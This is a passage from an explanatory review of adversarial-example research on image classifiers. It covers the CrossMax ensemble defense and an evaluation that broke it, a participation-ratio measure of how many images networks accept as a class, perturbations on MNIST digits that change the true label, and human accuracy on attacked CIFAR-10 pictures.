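Suppose two layers score "dog" above "car" by 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, while an attack has pushed a third layer's scores to 0 for "dog" and 20 for "car". Averaging the scores gives "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so the top class in every layer gets 0. The "dog" scores become 0, 0 and −20, and the "car" scores become −2, −1 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car",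 so it chooses "dog".

The results looked strong. Without adversarial training, the classifier reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%. Attacks on the classifier also changed images in ways people could interpret, such as by adding features of the target animal. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

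In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the released version of this defense, which had no adversarial training. They found that its random noise and the CrossMax rule made it hard for an attack program to find a useful gradient. So they attacked a simpler copy that averaged the layers' scores, and tried the resulting pictures on the real classifier. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each picture.

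| Attack, budget 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at the simpler copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The test used only 100 pictures from each collection, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. These figures come from a corrected report. Fort himself found that a programming error in the first version had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues could not test the version with adversarial training because its developers had not released it.

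Many hardened networks have gradients that make sense to people, but a network with such gradients isn't necessarily hard to attack. A classifier can respond to recognisable cat features when an attacker is free to redraw the whole picture, and still rely on fragile patterns that an attacker can exploit within 8 steps. Looking human-like under inspection is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using patterns people can't see.

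### How many different pictures a network calls a cat

Fort later helped to measure how far networks and people disagree across the whole range of possible pictures. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting pictures varied in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

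(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal axis. If pictures vary equally along two axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one axis dominates.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the ratio can't exceed 3,072. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes compare the 3,060 with a figure of about 20 for photographs, but the 20 comes from a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring pictures. That method gives at least 500 for the network, so the gap is very large on either measure.

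They argue that this explains why adversarial examples are so easy to find. If the pictures that a network calls "cat" spread out in almost every direction, some of them will lie close to any dog. In a simplified model, the "cat" pictures fill an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d) / 6

plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D at 3,072, the distance is about 500 when d is small, almost as far as one random picture is from another. When the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, it drops to about 50.

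If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower ratios. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, including the one that set the record in 2024, although nobody had trained them to reduce the ratio. The most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. Most of the pictures they accepted looked like noise, but in one network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

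Scale alone didn't help. For CLIP, a large vision-language model, the ratio was above 135,000 out of a maximum of 150,528. It was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between networks because Salvatore and colleagues estimated the human side from photographs. People would also accept many other pictures as cats, including drawings, negatives and photographs covered in noise, and including these could change the estimate substantially. For example, if photographs of cats vary equally along 10 axes, the ratio is 10. Adding noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions, with the same total variance as the photographs, raises the ratio to about 40. With three times the variance it is about 150, and with ten times it is about 870.

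Someone would have to measure how much noise people can tolerate in such small pictures. If they can tolerate a lot, the human figure could be close to the 250 of the most robust networks. Tolerance for noise can't explain the result for ordinary networks, though, because they confidently labelled what looks like pure static as a cat, which no person would do.

The 90% threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Ordinary networks are usually at least 95% confident about the test pictures they classify correctly, so most real photographs pass. Hardened networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident, so many real photographs of cats would fail. This stricter selection may partly explain their lower ratios. Setting the threshold according to each network's usual confidence would be fairer.

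Salvatore and colleagues also object to Ilyas and colleagues' view that non-robust features are simply useful patterns. They call accepting such features "a concession" that gives up on making machines see as people do. This is an objection only for someone who already wants machines to see that way. The measurements show that networks accept pictures people would reject, but a network could do so and still rely on patterns that predict labels in real photographs.

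### Small changes that alter the right answer

Borji points out that pixel distance is a poor guide to whether people would still give a picture the same label. Slightly rotating a digit changes many pixels without making it look different, while erasing a few important edges may change what people see.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to an image that change its correct label. For each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a program searched for the most similar example of a different digit, trying small shifts and rotations, and then made the original as much like that example as a set limit on the size of the change allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits.

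The larger of two limits let each pixel change by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white. At that limit, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers showed these digits to a network that came with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the test digits, no change within the 0.4 budget could make it give a wrong answer, as long as the original label was still correct. The network kept the original label for 96% of the automatic examples, but people no longer gave many of them that label. Because the network had learned to ignore changes that turn one digit into another, it agreed with people on only 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

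Unprotected networks did better on this test. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3. An unprotected network gave people's new answer for 33% of them, and an adversarially trained network did so for none. Only about 20 examples qualified, but larger sets of altered digits showed the same difference. Varying the position and angle of the digits during adversarial training helped, but the unprotected network still agreed with people more often.

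To solve the problem, a better measure of distance would have to place every picture of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any picture of another digit. Anyone who had such a measure could classify every new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding the perfect measure is as hard as building the perfect classifier.

They also found that a feature can be useful and robust without being one that people would use. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and small changes to the picture don't destroy this link. But nobody reads an 8 by counting bright pixels, and a thickly drawn 1 could have just as many. Adversarial training encourages a network to keep such features. It therefore selects features that are stable under one kind of change, and these only partly overlap with the features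 people use.

A budget of 0.4 is about 102 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps usual for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because in 2020 no network could withstand changes large enough to raise the problem in photographs. But they show that it could arise there too. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a total change of 19, less than the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues allowed. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so no single limit on the size of changes could make a network ignore the noise but respond to the pineapple.

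### How well people do on attacked pictures

By 2024, networks had become robust enough for the problem to appear in photographs at the usual perturbation size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label 90.46% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, close to the limit their formula predicts for networks. If both figures are right, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target, because reaching it would require a network to give some attacked pictures their original labels even though those labels no longer fit.

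The 90.46% figure comes from three raters who saw only the 2,629 pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the network. The researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right. This means that the raters correctly labelled about 64% of the pictures they saw, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

The attacks caused only some of the human errors. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Roughly a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100% may therefore come from pictures that were hard to recognise even before the attacks. However, the attacks were designed to fool a network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

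Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the pictures that no longer fit their labels. They kept a picture if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. On the remaining pictures, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The 17-point gap is a fairer measure of how far the network falls short of people. But AutoAttack makes new pictures for every network it tests, so people would have to check the pictures each time to keep the measure fair.
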